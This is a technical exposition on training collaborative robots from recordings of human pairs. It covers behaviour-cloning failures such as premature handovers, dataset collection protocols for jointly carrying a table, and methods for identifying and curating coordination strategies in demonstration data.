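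Suppose two carriers each respond to the other's sideways sway. Person 1 moves 1.1 centimetres for every centimetre the other moves, and person 2 moves 0.8. Each exchange multiplies a sway by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so a 1-centimetre sway shrinks to about 0.28 centimetres after ten exchanges. A robot then replaces person 2 and moves 1 centimetre for every centimetre. Its error on a recorded 1-centimetre sway is only 2 millimetres, but each exchange with the live partner now multiplies the sway by 1.1, so it reaches 2.6 centimetres after ten exchanges. This growth would not appear in a test against a recording of person 1, because the recording cannot react to the robot.

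Agents that practise together can notice such a failure and correct it, whereas agents that learn from fixed data get no such feedback, as *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024) explains. The paper uses a game in which two agents choose numbers $a_x$ and $a_y$ and both receive the reward

$$R(a_x, a_y) = a_x a_y$$

In a game where agents $x$ and $y$ each choose a number, they do well if both numbers are positive or both are negative. The derivative of the reward with respect to $a_y$ is $a_x$, so a positive recorded $a_x$ pushes agent $y$ towards positive numbers, which is the wrong direction if agent $x$ has since learned to choose negative ones. These agents can learn from a reward, whereas a cloned policy has only the recorded actions to learn from.

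People also change their behaviour for other reasons. Wang and colleagues stress that a robot must cope with people who adjust their strategy during the task. In *Overcooked*, cloned agents can get stuck when the game reaches a situation that the recordings do not cover.

The partner's appearance can cause distribution shift as well. In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), a robot learned to handle a shared object while a cooperative person or a passive support held the other side. A second robot later took over that side. The training images showed a human body that would be absent at deployment, so the researchers randomly altered that part of the images. The resulting policy could do its own part with outside support, but it had not yet learned to coordinate with the second robot.

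### Waiting for the other to lead

If both carriers try to lead, they may pull in different directions, and if both try to follow, the table doesn't move. Behaviour cloning can produce a robot that never starts the movement, even if person 2 often did in the demonstrations.

Suppose each pair stands still in front of the pillar for 20 time steps, and person 2 makes the first move in half of the 100 recordings. The data then contain about 2,000 observations in which person 2 stays still and 50 in which person 2 starts. If all these observations look alike, the probability of starting is about 2.4% at each step. A policy that picks the most likely action never starts. A policy that samples its actions takes about 40 steps on average to start if the partner does not, twice as long as the recorded pause.

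A follower can also fail by reacting too slowly. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which two humanoid robots carried an object, and the follower started walking only after it sensed force from the leader's movement. With a 54-kilogram robot and a leader moving at 0.1 metres per second, the follower had to step within about 0.72 seconds to keep the pair stable. It started after about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell. A person leading a robot while carrying a table might catch themselves, but would still feel the delay as drag.

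In *Safe Human-Robot Collaborative Transportation via Trust-Driven Role Adaptation* (Zheng, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2022), the robot's role changes during the task. The robot estimates what the person will do, plans its own movement and compares the estimate with the forces it measures. It weights the person's input against its own plan according to how accurate its estimates are. If the estimates are poor and the robot is approaching an obstacle the person may not know about, it stops, which also signals to the person to change course. This design relies on an explicit planner and does not learn the roles from recordings of human pairs.

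### Premature help in joint assembly

Action chunks can prevent endless waiting. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers of ACT found that a policy without chunks could pause indefinitely because the observations during a pause were so similar. A chunk can contain several steps of waiting followed by movement, so the robot starts moving again. When the robot works with a person, however, it may then move before the person is ready.

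Xu and colleagues studied this on three tabletop assembly tasks. They used 100 demonstrations per task, in which a second person steered the robot beside the seated collaborator. The robot's inputs were images from two cameras, the position and orientation of its hand, and the state of its gripper.

Xu and colleagues compared two models, and the smaller one often failed to recognise which part of the chair the person had started on. It made an average of 5.9 wrong commitments per trial, such as fetching the wrong screwdriver, while the larger model, π0.5, made 0.1. The researchers chose tasks in which a single observation was enough to show what the person wanted, so the smaller model probably failed to use a cue that was in view.

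π0.5 had a different weakness. It sometimes handed over a tool before the person had held out a hand. Xu and colleagues trace this to *action leakage*, in which an action chunk crosses the moment when the person signals readiness. The observation at the start of the chunk still shows a waiting person, but the chunk paired with it in the training data already includes the handover.

Their models predicted chunks of 16 steps from demonstrations sampled ten times a second. If a demonstrator waits eight seconds before moving the arm, the chunks for the last 15 of the 80 waiting observations, or about 19%, include some of the handover movement. If those observations look like the earlier ones, the policy will sometimes produce such a chunk in the middle of a wait. Doubling the length of the waits in the data would only halve that share.

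A leaked chunk can do more harm when the robot executes more steps before its next prediction. A robot that executes four steps can make at most three early movements before it checks the cameras again, while one that executes all 16 can make up to 15. But executing fewer steps also makes consecutive movements less consistent. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) presents a method that varies the number of steps during a task. It predicts the outcomes of several candidate chunks and executes only as far as those outcomes agree.

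### Steering the robot towards waiting

Xu and colleagues kept the longer execution and added a preference for waiting, without retraining the model. They first found the places where the robot's hand tended to wait in the demonstrations by clustering its positions. Near one of these places, the robot generates 16 candidate chunks and gives each a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, which is high if the chunk ends near the waiting position. While it refines the candidates, it repeatedly resamples them to approximate the distribution

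$$\pi_{\text{tilt}}(a \mid o) \propto \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\, e^{\lambda r(a)}$$

With their setting of $\lambda = 2$, a chunk with a reward of 1 gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight it would have with a reward of 0. The robot then executes the candidate with the highest reward. A second mechanism pulls the commanded position back toward the waiting position, provided at least one candidate stays close to it. Both mechanisms switch off once the hand leaves the area.

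This caution can slow the robot's reactions. If the person has just held out a hand and each candidate has a 95% chance of moving towards it, the chance that all 16 do so without resampling is $0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$, so a robot that picks the most cautious candidate would keep waiting more than half the time. In 50 handovers on the longest task, assembling a radio, the steered robot took an average of 0.40 seconds to react, compared with 0.29 seconds without steering.

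To measure premature handovers, Xu and colleagues had π0.5 hold an object for five minutes beside a person who sat still with their hands on the table. They ran eight trials per condition. The results table gives the average number of premature commitments (complete handovers that nobody had asked for) and the total distance the robot's hand moved while it should have been waiting.

| Steps executed per chunk | Commitments, no steering | Commitments, steering and pull | Movement, no steering | Movement, steering and pull |
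|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.04 m | 0.49 m |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.29 m | 0.23 m |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.20 m | 0.24 m |
| 16 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.06 m | 0.07 m |

Premature commitments were rare except when the robot executed all 16 steps, and even then they varied widely between trials. Unwanted movement was a more general problem. The pull and steering together reduced it at every setting, but neither did so reliably alone. With the pull but no steering, the robot moved more than 3 metres at both 12 and 16 steps.

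The problem was much worse on the radio task. With 12 steps per chunk, the robot averaged 7 premature commitments in five minutes without steering and 0 with it. Each condition had only two runs, but together with the 0.2 in the larger test, the result suggests that the rate depends heavily on the handover. Xu and colleagues also noticed more false starts when the person moved around, so tests with a motionless person may understate the problem.

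Sixteen people then assembled the radio twice, once with a robot that executed four steps at a time without steering and once with a steered robot that executed 12. Neither version made a premature commitment. The steered robot finished significantly faster and had fewer failures that required a reset, although it made more small mistakes, such as having to grasp an object again. Eleven participants preferred it, mostly because it was smoother and faster. The other five found the four-step robot more accurate. The questionnaires showed no significant differences, and both versions got below-average usability scores.

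The steered robot also bumped into participants' hands more often, eight times compared with once (an average of 0.5 and 0.06 collisions per person). Most were light touches, and nobody was hurt. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the longer execution horizon, which leaves the robot less able to respond to a moving hand. Seven of the eight collisions happened outside the areas where the pull operates, which supports their explanation. Most occurred when people held their hand higher than the demonstrators had and near the edge of the camera's view, so distribution shift probably contributed too.

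The study compares two practical ways of avoiding premature help, but the two versions differed in both steering and execution length, so it cannot show how much each difference contributed to the faster work. None of the tasks involved carrying an object together, where an early movement would pull on the partner.

Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their joint tasks, where the most common failure specific to collaboration was that the agent started a step before the person had finished theirs. They report that varied waiting times stopped premature movement after an instruction, while Xu and colleagues found that extra waiting data made false starts less likely but did not eliminate them. The tasks differ, and only Xu and colleagues give counts of false starts, so it is unclear how far better data alone can solve the problem.

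The amount of training data matters for the parts of a task that involve another person. When Xu and colleagues trained π0.5 on between 20 and 100 radio demonstrations, 20 were enough for it to handle objects without errors in five trials, but it needed up to 60 to learn the handovers reliably.

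## Recording pairs of people

A robot can learn to wait for a partner's hand, or to turn when a partner carrying the same object turns, only if the recordings include what the demonstrators were responding to. Researchers determine much of what the recordings include when they decide what the demonstrators control, how often the same two people work together and what instructions they get.

### Free movement, teleoperation or both

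The simplest option is to record two people doing the task with their own bodies. *CoCarry* (2026) provides 220 such sequences as source data for humanoid robots, with the motion of both people and the object synchronized. The carriers can feel the load and see each other, so they coordinate much as they normally would. But the recordings contain no robot actions, and robots differ from people in reach, strength and speed.

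Alternatively, two people can each steer a robot. This produces actions that the robots can carry out, but one of the robots takes the place of the future human partner, and both operators have to work at the robots' pace.

In HABIT and in Xu and colleagues' assembly study, one person worked beside a robot that a second person steered. The robot's cameras therefore recorded a real partner who was reacting to a real robot. A gap remains because the operator may know or see things that the cameras miss. Every minute of data also requires a robot and an operator.

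Virtual tasks avoid most of the hardware. In one dataset from Koc University, two people used haptic devices to move a rectangle together through a maze-like virtual environment. An agent that will work in the same virtual world has the same body there as the demonstrators had. A physical robot would still have to handle real weight and friction.

*DUET* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) combined free human movement with teleoperation. The team trained a co-policy based on ACT on 60 recordings of two people, then fine-tuned it on 30 recordings in which two operators steered a Unitree G1 humanoid and a wheeled Vega1 robot. They extracted nine 3D points per body from the video of the two people. People work faster than teleoperated robots, so the human clips were shorter by a factor of 1.5, and the team rescaled the velocities to match.

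The table compares the average time per successful recording. It also compares the total collection time for DUET with that for a policy trained only on 50 robot recordings.

| Task | One human recording | One robot recording | Total, DUET | Total, 50 robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 40 s | 322 s | 201 min | 268 min |
| Move a box onto a table | 64 s | 284 s | 207 min | 237 min |
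| Tilt a board to empty it | 28 s | 168 s | 112 min | 140 min |
| Hand over a doll | 37 s | 139 s | 106 min | 116 min |

Recording people was 5.4 times faster on average than teleoperation, even though the team's most experienced operator did the teleoperation. DUET reduced the total time by only 8% to 25%, because most of its time still went into its 30 robot recordings. Its policy succeeded more often on all four tasks than policies trained on 30 or 50 robot recordings alone. The policy trained on 50 robot recordings succeeded in between 33% and 50% of its trials.

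Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to smoother movement and better handling of objects, so it may have little to do with coordination. One policy controlled both robots, so neither had to adapt to an unfamiliar partner. The evaluation measures success and collection time, but not how the pairs' strategies varied or whether that variety survived fine-tuning. For example, if the 60 human recordings had included both routes past a pillar and the 30 robot recordings only one, fine-tuning might have erased the other without lowering the success rate.

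HABIT provides evidence on whether a person needs to be present. It contains 10,563 recordings of 60 tasks, 164 hours in total. For four of the tasks, Song and colleagues trained π0.5 and a similar model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on about 200 recordings with a person present and, separately, on about 200 in which the same operator did the robot's part alone. Data with a person present improved both models most on tasks where the person and robot worked side by side, such as sorting waste. It made little difference when the robot had to fetch a donut that the written instruction already identified.

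In none of these four tasks do the person and robot depend on each other physically, because a robot cannot do its part of such a task alone. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about tasks like carrying a table together. Song and colleagues also credit their whole recording procedure, not just the person's presence. In an early version, operators stopped the robot's arms when the person came close, and the trained policy often hit the person. The policy learned to move out of the way only after operators started pulling the arms back.

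On the two tasks where Song and colleagues added recordings without a person to those with one, the policy trained on both did best, whether or not a person was present during the test. The policy trained only on recordings with a person could not place food in a container when working alone, because it kept waiting for someone to point.

### More pairs or more trials

Recruiting a new pair takes more effort than asking the same pair to repeat a task. *Multi-sensor Dataset of Multiple Sequential Human-to-Human Object Handovers* therefore has only 12 pairs but 1,440 handovers, or 120 per pair. Repetition gives a robot many examples of how to grasp and release an object, but it adds much less information about coordination strategies if pairs tend to repeat the strategy they chose first.

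A formula from survey statistics shows how much less. For $n$ pairs with $m$ trials each, the effective number of independent recordings is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the choices a pair makes in different trials. It is 0 if each pair chooses afresh every time and 1 if a pair never changes its route. Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ for the table. The standard error in the last column is the typical error when estimating that 60% of pairs take route A.

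| Design for 100 recordings | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs, 1 trial each | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 50 pairs, 2 trials each | 56 | 6.6 points |
| 10 pairs, 10 trials each | 12 | 14 points |

With ten pairs, the effective number never exceeds $10/0.8 = 12.5$, however many trials they do. A small number of pairs can also miss a strategy. If 5% of pairs always take a third route, the probability that ten pairs include none of them is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. For 50 pairs, it is about 0.08.

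Recordings of other tasks can make up for some of the missing recordings of a new task. Song and colleagues first trained π0.5 on 41 other HABIT tasks, then on 100 recordings of a person and robot dusting a shelf together. The model succeeded in 60% of trials, while a model without the training on other tasks never exceeded 45%, even with 200 dusting recordings.

### How a pair's conventions become private

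Practice also changes how a pair communicates. In the first trial, one carrier may ask "left?" and wait for an answer. By the tenth, a slight pull on the table may be enough, but only because both people remember what that pull meant in earlier trials.

Suppose a pull to the left means "let's go left" in half of the pairs and "swing your end out to the right" in the other half. Within each pair, the pull predicts the route perfectly. But if both conventions are equally common among pairs on either route, the pull and the route are unrelated in the pooled recordings. A policy trained on them would again guess 60/40, unless it could tell which convention was in use. If all the recordings came from one practised pair, the policy would learn the signal well, but a new partner would not know it.

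HABIT has about ten human participants, all employed to collect data, so they had plenty of time to develop habits. Averaged over six tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 76% of trials with a familiar person and 64% with people who did not appear in the training data. Most of the drop came from errors in handling objects, although the robot also misread pointing gestures more often. The new people were chosen to have different builds, so this test cannot isolate the effect of unfamiliar habits.

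Changing partners helps separate one person's habits from a pair's conventions. If Ana works only with Ben, nobody can tell whether a tendency to turn late belongs to her or to the pair. Five people can form ten pairs, which gives each person four partners. Conventions may still spread through the group, so it is safer to record several groups that do not mix.

### Free or prescribed strategies

Song and colleagues first gave their demonstrators loose instructions, such as to work together to clean a shelf with a duster. The resulting recordings differed substantially in who did which step and in what order. The team therefore wrote a *task workflow* for each task, a diagram that assigns every step to the person or the robot and shows which steps must come first. They did not report how many strategies the loose instructions had produced. They also did not train a policy on those recordings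 for comparison, so HABIT does not show how much the workflows helped.

Telling pairs which strategy to use makes the data more consistent, so the robot is less likely to average conflicting demonstrations or switch between them. But a future partner will not have seen the prescribed strategy, and if they start with a different step, the robot may have no example to follow.

Telling both people which route to take can also remove the moment when they agree on one. Two carriers who both know that they must take route A have no reason to exchange a glance in front of the pillar. The robot could learn to walk route A from such a recording, but not how to find out which route its partner wants. To keep signals like the glance, the experimenter can tell only one carrier where to go, as in the 2017 carrying study with the leader's tablet. The other carrier then has to get the information from the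 partner, and the sensors can record how.

Another approach is to prescribe how a pair moves. In *Classification of Co-Manipulation Modus with Human-Human Teams* (2024), Freeman, Moss and colleagues had 30 pairs carry a 27-kilogram object, 1.2 metres long with handles like a stretcher's. The five obstacles were a straight path, a hallway with a step, a box to lift the object over, a row of three columns, and a corner so tight that the carriers had to roll the object 90 degrees.

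Each pair first completed two rounds of all five obstacles without instructions about how to move, then three rounds under each of four conditions. In one, the carriers imagined an injured friend on the stretcher and hurried. In another, they pretended to carry a bomb and moved smoothly, with a small pendulum on top to show how steady they were. In a third, they pretended to be furniture movers who must not touch the walls. In the last, they moved in whatever way felt normal. Each pair completed 70 tasks over the 14 rounds, for a planned total of 2,100.

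The team then trained a neural network to identify the condition from three seconds of force and motion data. They used 24 pairs for training and the other six for testing, and repeated this with ten different splits. On average, the network recognised smooth carrying 94% of the time, hurried carrying 72%, normal carrying 51% and obstacle avoidance 35%. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Freeman and colleagues concluded that two of the conditions were very similar and dropped normal carrying, after which accuracy was as high as 89%.

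People probably avoid walls whether or not anyone tells them to, so a researcher can't rely on the instructions alone and still has to check what the pair did. The dataset is also of limited use for studying routes, because the experimenters told the pairs which direction to take through the obstacles. The carriers had some freedom in how they turned the object between the columns.

For the table, only free trials show how often people choose each route. Prescribed trials are better for adding examples of a rare route. A team that collects both should do the free trials first, because people may repeat a route they were just told to take.

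### Fixed or changing roles

When each person has a fixed role, every recording can be clearly labeled. Al-Yacoub and Flanagan (2020) recorded a leader and a follower who moved a 10-kilogram load and were allowed to communicate only by touch. A robot that will only follow could learn from data like this. But the follower never has to take over or work out who is leading, so a robot trained on such recordings may do badly with a partner who expects it to take the initiative.

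Gomes, Maurice and Ivaldi (2020), in *Andy Data Human Human Object Co-manipulation*, recorded a shared task both with and without fixed leader and follower roles. Researchers can therefore compare the trials without fixed roles to clear examples of leading and following.

Having the two people swap ends is useful even when they decide who leads. If the taller person always walks in front, the robot cannot separate the effects of height from those of position. The person in front may not be the leader, so position and leadership need separate labels. If the sensors record what both people could see and feel, each recording can train a policy for either end of the table. A hundred recordings then provide 200 individual trajectories, but only 100 choices of route.

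### Speech, force and gaze

Talking between demonstrators causes the most trouble when nobody records it, because the data then lack the spoken cues. Song and colleagues recorded no audio and banned any coordination signal their recordings would not capture. Freeman and colleagues attached a microphone to the object being carried and recorded both carriers.

If the robot will not process speech, banning talk keeps the demonstrations closer to what it can use. But silent pairs may develop gestures or pulls that people don't use when they can talk. Recorded speech can also help researchers even if the robot never processes it. For example, if someone says "left" two seconds before the table moves, the word marks the moment of agreement much more precisely than the motion does.

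Force matters most when two people hold the same object, and it is best to measure it at both ends. Suppose two people are carrying a table, and one pushes forward with 30 newtons while the other pushes back with 10. The 20-newton difference accelerates the table, and 10 newtons from each side cancel out. Freeman and colleagues calculate this cancelled part as the *interaction force* and explain that carriers apply such extra force to steady the object or to communicate with each other. With a sensor at only one end, a researcher would have to estimate the other force from the table's mass and acceleration.

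Instruments can change the behaviour they measure. Freeman and colleagues hid the force sensors and a laptop inside a wooden box so that people would not handle it like expensive equipment. They synchronised the audio and video with a loud clap at the start.

Gaze is harder to capture. In HABIT, the person wore a head-mounted camera, which shows roughly where the head points but not where the eyes look. The policies used only the three cameras on the robot's side. Song and colleagues blurred all faces in the public version. When they retrained π0.5 on the blurred videos, the success rate on each task changed by at most one trial in 20, so the policy did not need faces for these tasks. But blurring probably makes the videos unsuitable for studying glances. If glances matter, researchers should extract gaze direction before blurring the faces.

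### Metadata

Without metadata, a later researcher may be unable to tell a habit from a strategy. Filtering and balancing a dataset depend on at least these details for every recording:

| Information | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Pair | To keep one pair's recordings from being counted as independent choices |
| Person | To recognise the same habits with different partners |
| Role and position | To distinguish the leader from the person in front |
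| Instruction | To separate free choices from prescribed ones |
| Trial order | To find conventions that developed through practice |

Researchers also need to know who is in each recording when they set data aside for testing. If they split the recordings at random, the same pair can end up in both the training and the test data, which makes the policy seem better at working with strangers than it is. When people change partners, splitting by pair is not enough, because the same person can still appear in both sets. The test data should then come from a separate group of people.

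*Details Motion #3776* (2025), an entry in KIT's motion database for a tray-carrying recording, lists the date, a number for each of the two people, the objects and the starting positions. The numbers let researchers identify the same person again without using a name.

Researchers recording pairs of people can easily forget to describe the room. In *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026) trained their carrying robot's motion predictor on Freeman and colleagues' data, which do not include the shapes and positions of the obstacles. They reconstructed each route by averaging the recorded paths, which was reasonable because the experimenters had prescribed the routes. If pairs choose their own routes past a pillar, the average path could run through it. Yang and Mavrogiannis also count 31 pairs in the dataset, one more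 than the original paper. A complete list of pairs would help to resolve this discrepancy.

### A protocol for carrying the table

The following plan produces 100 free recordings from 25 people. Fifty pairs with no members in common would give somewhat more independent choices, but would require 100 people.

1. Divide the 25 people into five groups of five that do not meet. Within each group, let everyone work with everyone else, which makes ten pairs per group and 50 in total.
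2. Measure the room, the pillar and the table. Name the routes after fixed points in the room, because two carriers who face each other have opposite lefts.
3. Let each person get used to the table's weight before the first trial, away from the pillar.
4. Ask each pair to carry the table to the far side of the room, without mentioning a route or a leader. Have them do it twice and swap ends in between. Randomise the order of the pairs.
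5. Allow talking, and give each person a microphone. Record the table's motion, the forces at both ends and the view from each end, with one clock for all sensors.
6. When a group has finished all its free trials, record one more carry per pair in which only one person sees a card with the route. Show each route equally often. Label these 50 recordings as instructed and keep them separate from the 100 free ones.
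7. After each carry, note the pair, both people, their positions, the instruction, the trial number for the pair and for each person, and the route they took. Ask both people separately who led, and keep both answers if they disagree.
8. Set one whole group aside for testing. This leaves 80 free recordings for training and 20 from people the robot has never encountered.

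## Finding and curating the strategies in a dataset

The protocol leaves 80 free recordings from 40 pairs for training. Before training a policy on them, a researcher should find out which strategies they contain and whether the differences between recordings are errors or coordination. The researcher first labels or clusters each joint trajectory, then counts the labels by pair, finds the moment at which the strategies branch, and decides whether to filter, rebalance or label the data, or collect more. The test group is excluded from these steps so that nobody tunes the training data to it.

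### Labelling joint trajectories

For the table, it is enough to label each demonstration A or B by which side of the pillar the middle of the table passes. Where nobody can list the strategies in advance, clustering can suggest them.

It is best to use both people's movements from start to finish, because one person's movements can be ambiguous. Someone standing beside a half-built chair may be waiting for their partner to hold out a hand, or may have forgotten the next step. The partner's movements help to tell these apart.

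In *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) clustered recordings of human pairs in five *Overcooked* kitchens. They define a strategy as the way a team orders its tasks and divides them between the players. In some teams each player always did the same tasks, while in others each did whichever task came next.

The analysis first reduced each recording to a single sequence of both players' events, using seven kinds of event such as picking up an onion or serving soup. A hidden Markov model then summarised each sequence as a shorter list of phases. Finally, k-means clustering, which assigns each item to the nearest of $K$ centres, grouped teams with similar phases.

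The researcher has to choose $K$. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni tried many combinations of $K$ and the number of phases, and kept the one with the highest *silhouette score*. For one recording, the score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other recordings in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If the paths on route A are 20 centimetres apart on average and 120 centimetres from those on route B, a typical recording of route A scores 100/120 ≈ 0.83.

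A high score means that the clusters are well separated, but they could differ in walking speed rather than strategy. In the *Overcooked* data, the score also depended more on the number of phases than on the number of clusters, so it was weak evidence of how many strategies there were.

It helps to look at a typical recording from each cluster. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) does this for a maze task, also using k-means and silhouette scores. The cluster centres differed in the order in which the human and the robot picked up jewels and stood on buttons.

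Other algorithms determine the number of clusters from the data. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), an economics experiment, applies one such algorithm, HDBSCAN, to complete matches between team members and finds seven clusters. In five of them, nearly everyone coordinated on the team task, and the clusters differed mainly in how much people invested in team skills and when. In the other two, coordination often broke down. A cluster of joint trajectories can therefore represent a common failure, which a robot should not learn as a strategy.

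### Counting pairs and finding the branch

Suppose the 80 recordings contain 48 of route A and 32 of route B. Each pair carried the table twice, with these results:

| Routes in the two carries | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A both times | 22 |
| B both times | 14 |
| One of each | 4 |

If pairs had chosen a route independently each time, about 19 of the 40 would have taken both routes. Only four did, so the 32 recordings of route B, which came from 18 pairs, are closer to 18 separate decisions than to 32. Still, 18 pairs are enough to show that route B is not just one pair's habit. If all 32 recordings had come from two pairs in a longer study, a new partner might never use it.

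The metadata also allow strategies to be counted by person. If all four of Ana's pairs take route B and the other six pairs in her group take route A, Ana probably prefers route B and tends to lead.

*Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (2024) clusters the games of 14 players of a cooking game without using their identities, then checks the clusters against who played. The overlap suggests that the clusters reflect real behaviour. In a dataset of pairs, however, a cluster that matches one pair exactly is a reason for caution, because it may contain only that pair's conventions.

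The next task is to find where the strategies separate. Pairs walk at different speeds, so it is better to align the recordings by distance from the pillar than by time. At each distance, the researcher trains a small classifier to predict the route from what the robot could have observed so far, and tests it on pairs outside its training data. Far from the pillar, the classifier can do no better than always guessing A, which is right 60% of the time. The strategies begin to separate at the distance where its accuracy rises above 60%.

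Running this test separately for each sensor shows which one predicts the route earliest. If the forces at the handles predict the route from 1.6 metres away, but the table's position predicts it only from 1 metre away, a robot with force sensors can predict the route 0.6 metres sooner. At half a metre per second, this gives it 1.2 more seconds to respond.

A longer task can branch several times. With three independent choices between two options, there are eight complete strategies, so 80 recordings provide only ten examples of each on average. Labelling each branch separately gives about 40 examples per option, but this is safe only if the choices are independent. An early choice can restrict later ones, as when a pair that assembles the back of a chair first has to use a different order later.

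### Separating coordination from noise

Both high and low variance can mislead a researcher who is curating demonstrations. At the moment of turning, person 2's sideways direction has a variance of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1 for values between $-1$ and $+1$. A researcher who used variance to find inconsistent moments would pick this one first, although no pair did anything wrong. A carrier who always takes route A and drags the partner along produces very consistent data, but a robot trained on it would learn to drag people.

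A better question is how much of the variation the partner's behaviour explains. *Conditional entropy* measures how uncertain one variable remains when another is known. For person 2's route $X$ and the scene $S$, it is

$$H(X \mid S) = -\sum_s p(s) \sum_x p(x \mid s) \log_2 p(x \mid s)$$

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the table example, the scene is the same in every recording, so

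$$H(X \mid S) = -0.6 \log_2 0.6 - 0.4 \log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

This is the 0.67 nats from before in another unit. Now let $Y$ be the partner's route. Both people always take the same one, so $H(X \mid S, Y) = 0$. The difference between the two entropies is the *conditional mutual information*:

$$I(X; Y \mid S) = H(X \mid S) - H(X \mid S, Y) \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

All of the apparent inconsistency in person 2's route is therefore coordination with person 1.

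For this *partner-conditioned test* to show what a robot could do, $Y$ should contain only what the partner did before person 2 began to turn. Two people holding the same table can hardly take different routes, so the partner's route nearly determines person 2's, but the robot doesn't know the partner's route until the partner has taken it. Suppose the partner pulls the table slightly to one side beforehand, and the pull matches the eventual route in 90% of carries on each route. Knowing the pull then reduces the entropy from 0.97 to about 0.46 bits.

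Not all of the remaining 0.46 bits are noise. Person 1 may have given a cue that nobody recorded, such as a glance. In some carries person 2 chose the route, so person 1's earlier movements couldn't have predicted it. The researcher can find these cases by reversing the test to see whether person 2's early movements predict what person 1 does next. A stumble can also provoke a reaction, but its effect soon fades, unlike that of a choice of route. Variation that neither person's behaviour nor the scene explains can't be distinguished from noise using the recordings alone.

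Conditional entropy is hard to calculate directly from so few recordings. Every pull is slightly different, so a simple count would find one route for each exact pull and give an entropy of zero. Researchers can instead train two predictors of person 2's route, one using only the scene and the other also using the partner's earlier behaviour, and compare their log losses on pairs left out of training. On average, a predictor's loss can't be lower than the true conditional entropy, so a poor predictor makes the data look noisier than they are. As a check, researchers can randomly swap the partners' movements between recordings, which should remove the advantage of the predictor that uses them.

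### Compatibility with a base policy

Most published methods for curating demonstrations were not designed for pairs of people. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) addresses the case where one person has already trained a robot and other people add demonstrations. One operator might move across the table to a nut and then down, while another moves down and then across. Both ways work, but a policy trained on a few examples of one and many of the other can fail.

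Their method starts with a *base policy*, which is really a group of five neural networks trained on the first operator's demonstrations. For each step of a new demonstration, it measures two things. The *novelty* of the state $s$ is how much the five networks disagree about what to do. The likelihood of the action $a$ is high if it is close to the action the base policy predicts. The compatibility of the step is

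$$M(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\!\left(\dfrac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s) - a)^2}{\lambda},\, 1\right) & \text{if novelty}(s) < \eta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The thresholds $\lambda$ and $\eta$ come from a few demonstrations known to be compatible or incompatible. A step scores 0 if the base policy is confident and the new operator takes a very different action. In an unfamiliar state, any action scores 1, because the base policy is uncertain there and more data should help.

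Gandhi and colleagues tested the score as a filter on three simulated tasks. They added demonstrations from one operator at a time to the base data, with and without the incompatible samples. The table gives the success rate without filtering, then with it. Operator 1 on the nut tasks had also provided the base data.

| Added data | Square nut | Round nut | Hammer in a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 38.7% | 13.3% | 24.7% |
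| Operator 1 | 54.3% → 61.0% | 26.7% → 32.0% | 38.0% → 39.7% |
| Operator 2 | 40.3% → 42.0% | 22.0% → 26.7% | 33.3% → 32.7% |
| Operator 3 | 37.3% → 42.7% | 17.3% → 18.0% | 8.0% → 12.0% |
| Operator 4 | 27.3% → 37.3% | 7.3% → 13.3% | 4.0% → 4.0% |

Filtering raised the success rate in ten of the twelve cases, though often by less than the variation between training runs. On the hammer task, training on the filtered data from operators 3 and 4 still gave much worse results than the base policy, contrary to Gandhi and colleagues' conclusion that filtered data do at least as well. One possible reason is that the score accepts any action in an unfamiliar state, including mistakes.

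They then used the score during recording. New operators first watched five of the base operator's demonstrations. As they recorded their own, a light turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. The system rejected a demonstration if more than 5% of its steps scored 0, and showed the operator the three worst passages next to a similar base demonstration.

| Task | Base policy | Uninstructed operators | Operators with feedback |
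|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut (16 people) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer (4 people) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Tip a fried egg onto a plate, real robot (4 people) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

In the egg task, the base operator always tilted the pan forwards. Some uninstructed people tilted it sideways, and the resulting policy moved sideways and forwards at once and failed. Feedback helped much more than filtering the demonstrations afterwards. Filtering raised the uninstructed results only to 9.7% for the round nut and 22.0% for the hammer. But everyone in the hammer and egg studies recorded demonstrations without feedback first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

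The main limitation, which Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method treats the first operator's way as the correct one. If that person pours the cereal before the milk, the system will steer everyone else towards doing the same, whatever they prefer.

For pairs, this can remove the behaviour that the robot needs. Suppose the base data contain only route A. In front of the pillar, the base policy confidently predicts $-1$. A pair that takes route B produces $+1$, so the squared error is 4. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the value used for the square nut, the turn scores 0. If the turn takes up more than 5% of the carry, the system rejects the recording, even though person 2 did what the partner wanted.

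Including the partner's movements in the state could change this result. The base data contains no pull towards route B, so a state that includes one may count as novel and the turn as compatible. This depends on whether the five networks' predictions differ when the pull is unfamiliar, as the pull could also have no effect on any of them.

### Scoring by information, outcome and influence

Newer methods do not need a first operator to set the standard. *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods that evaluate demonstrations by their own properties from those that evaluate them by their usefulness for a policy or target dataset.

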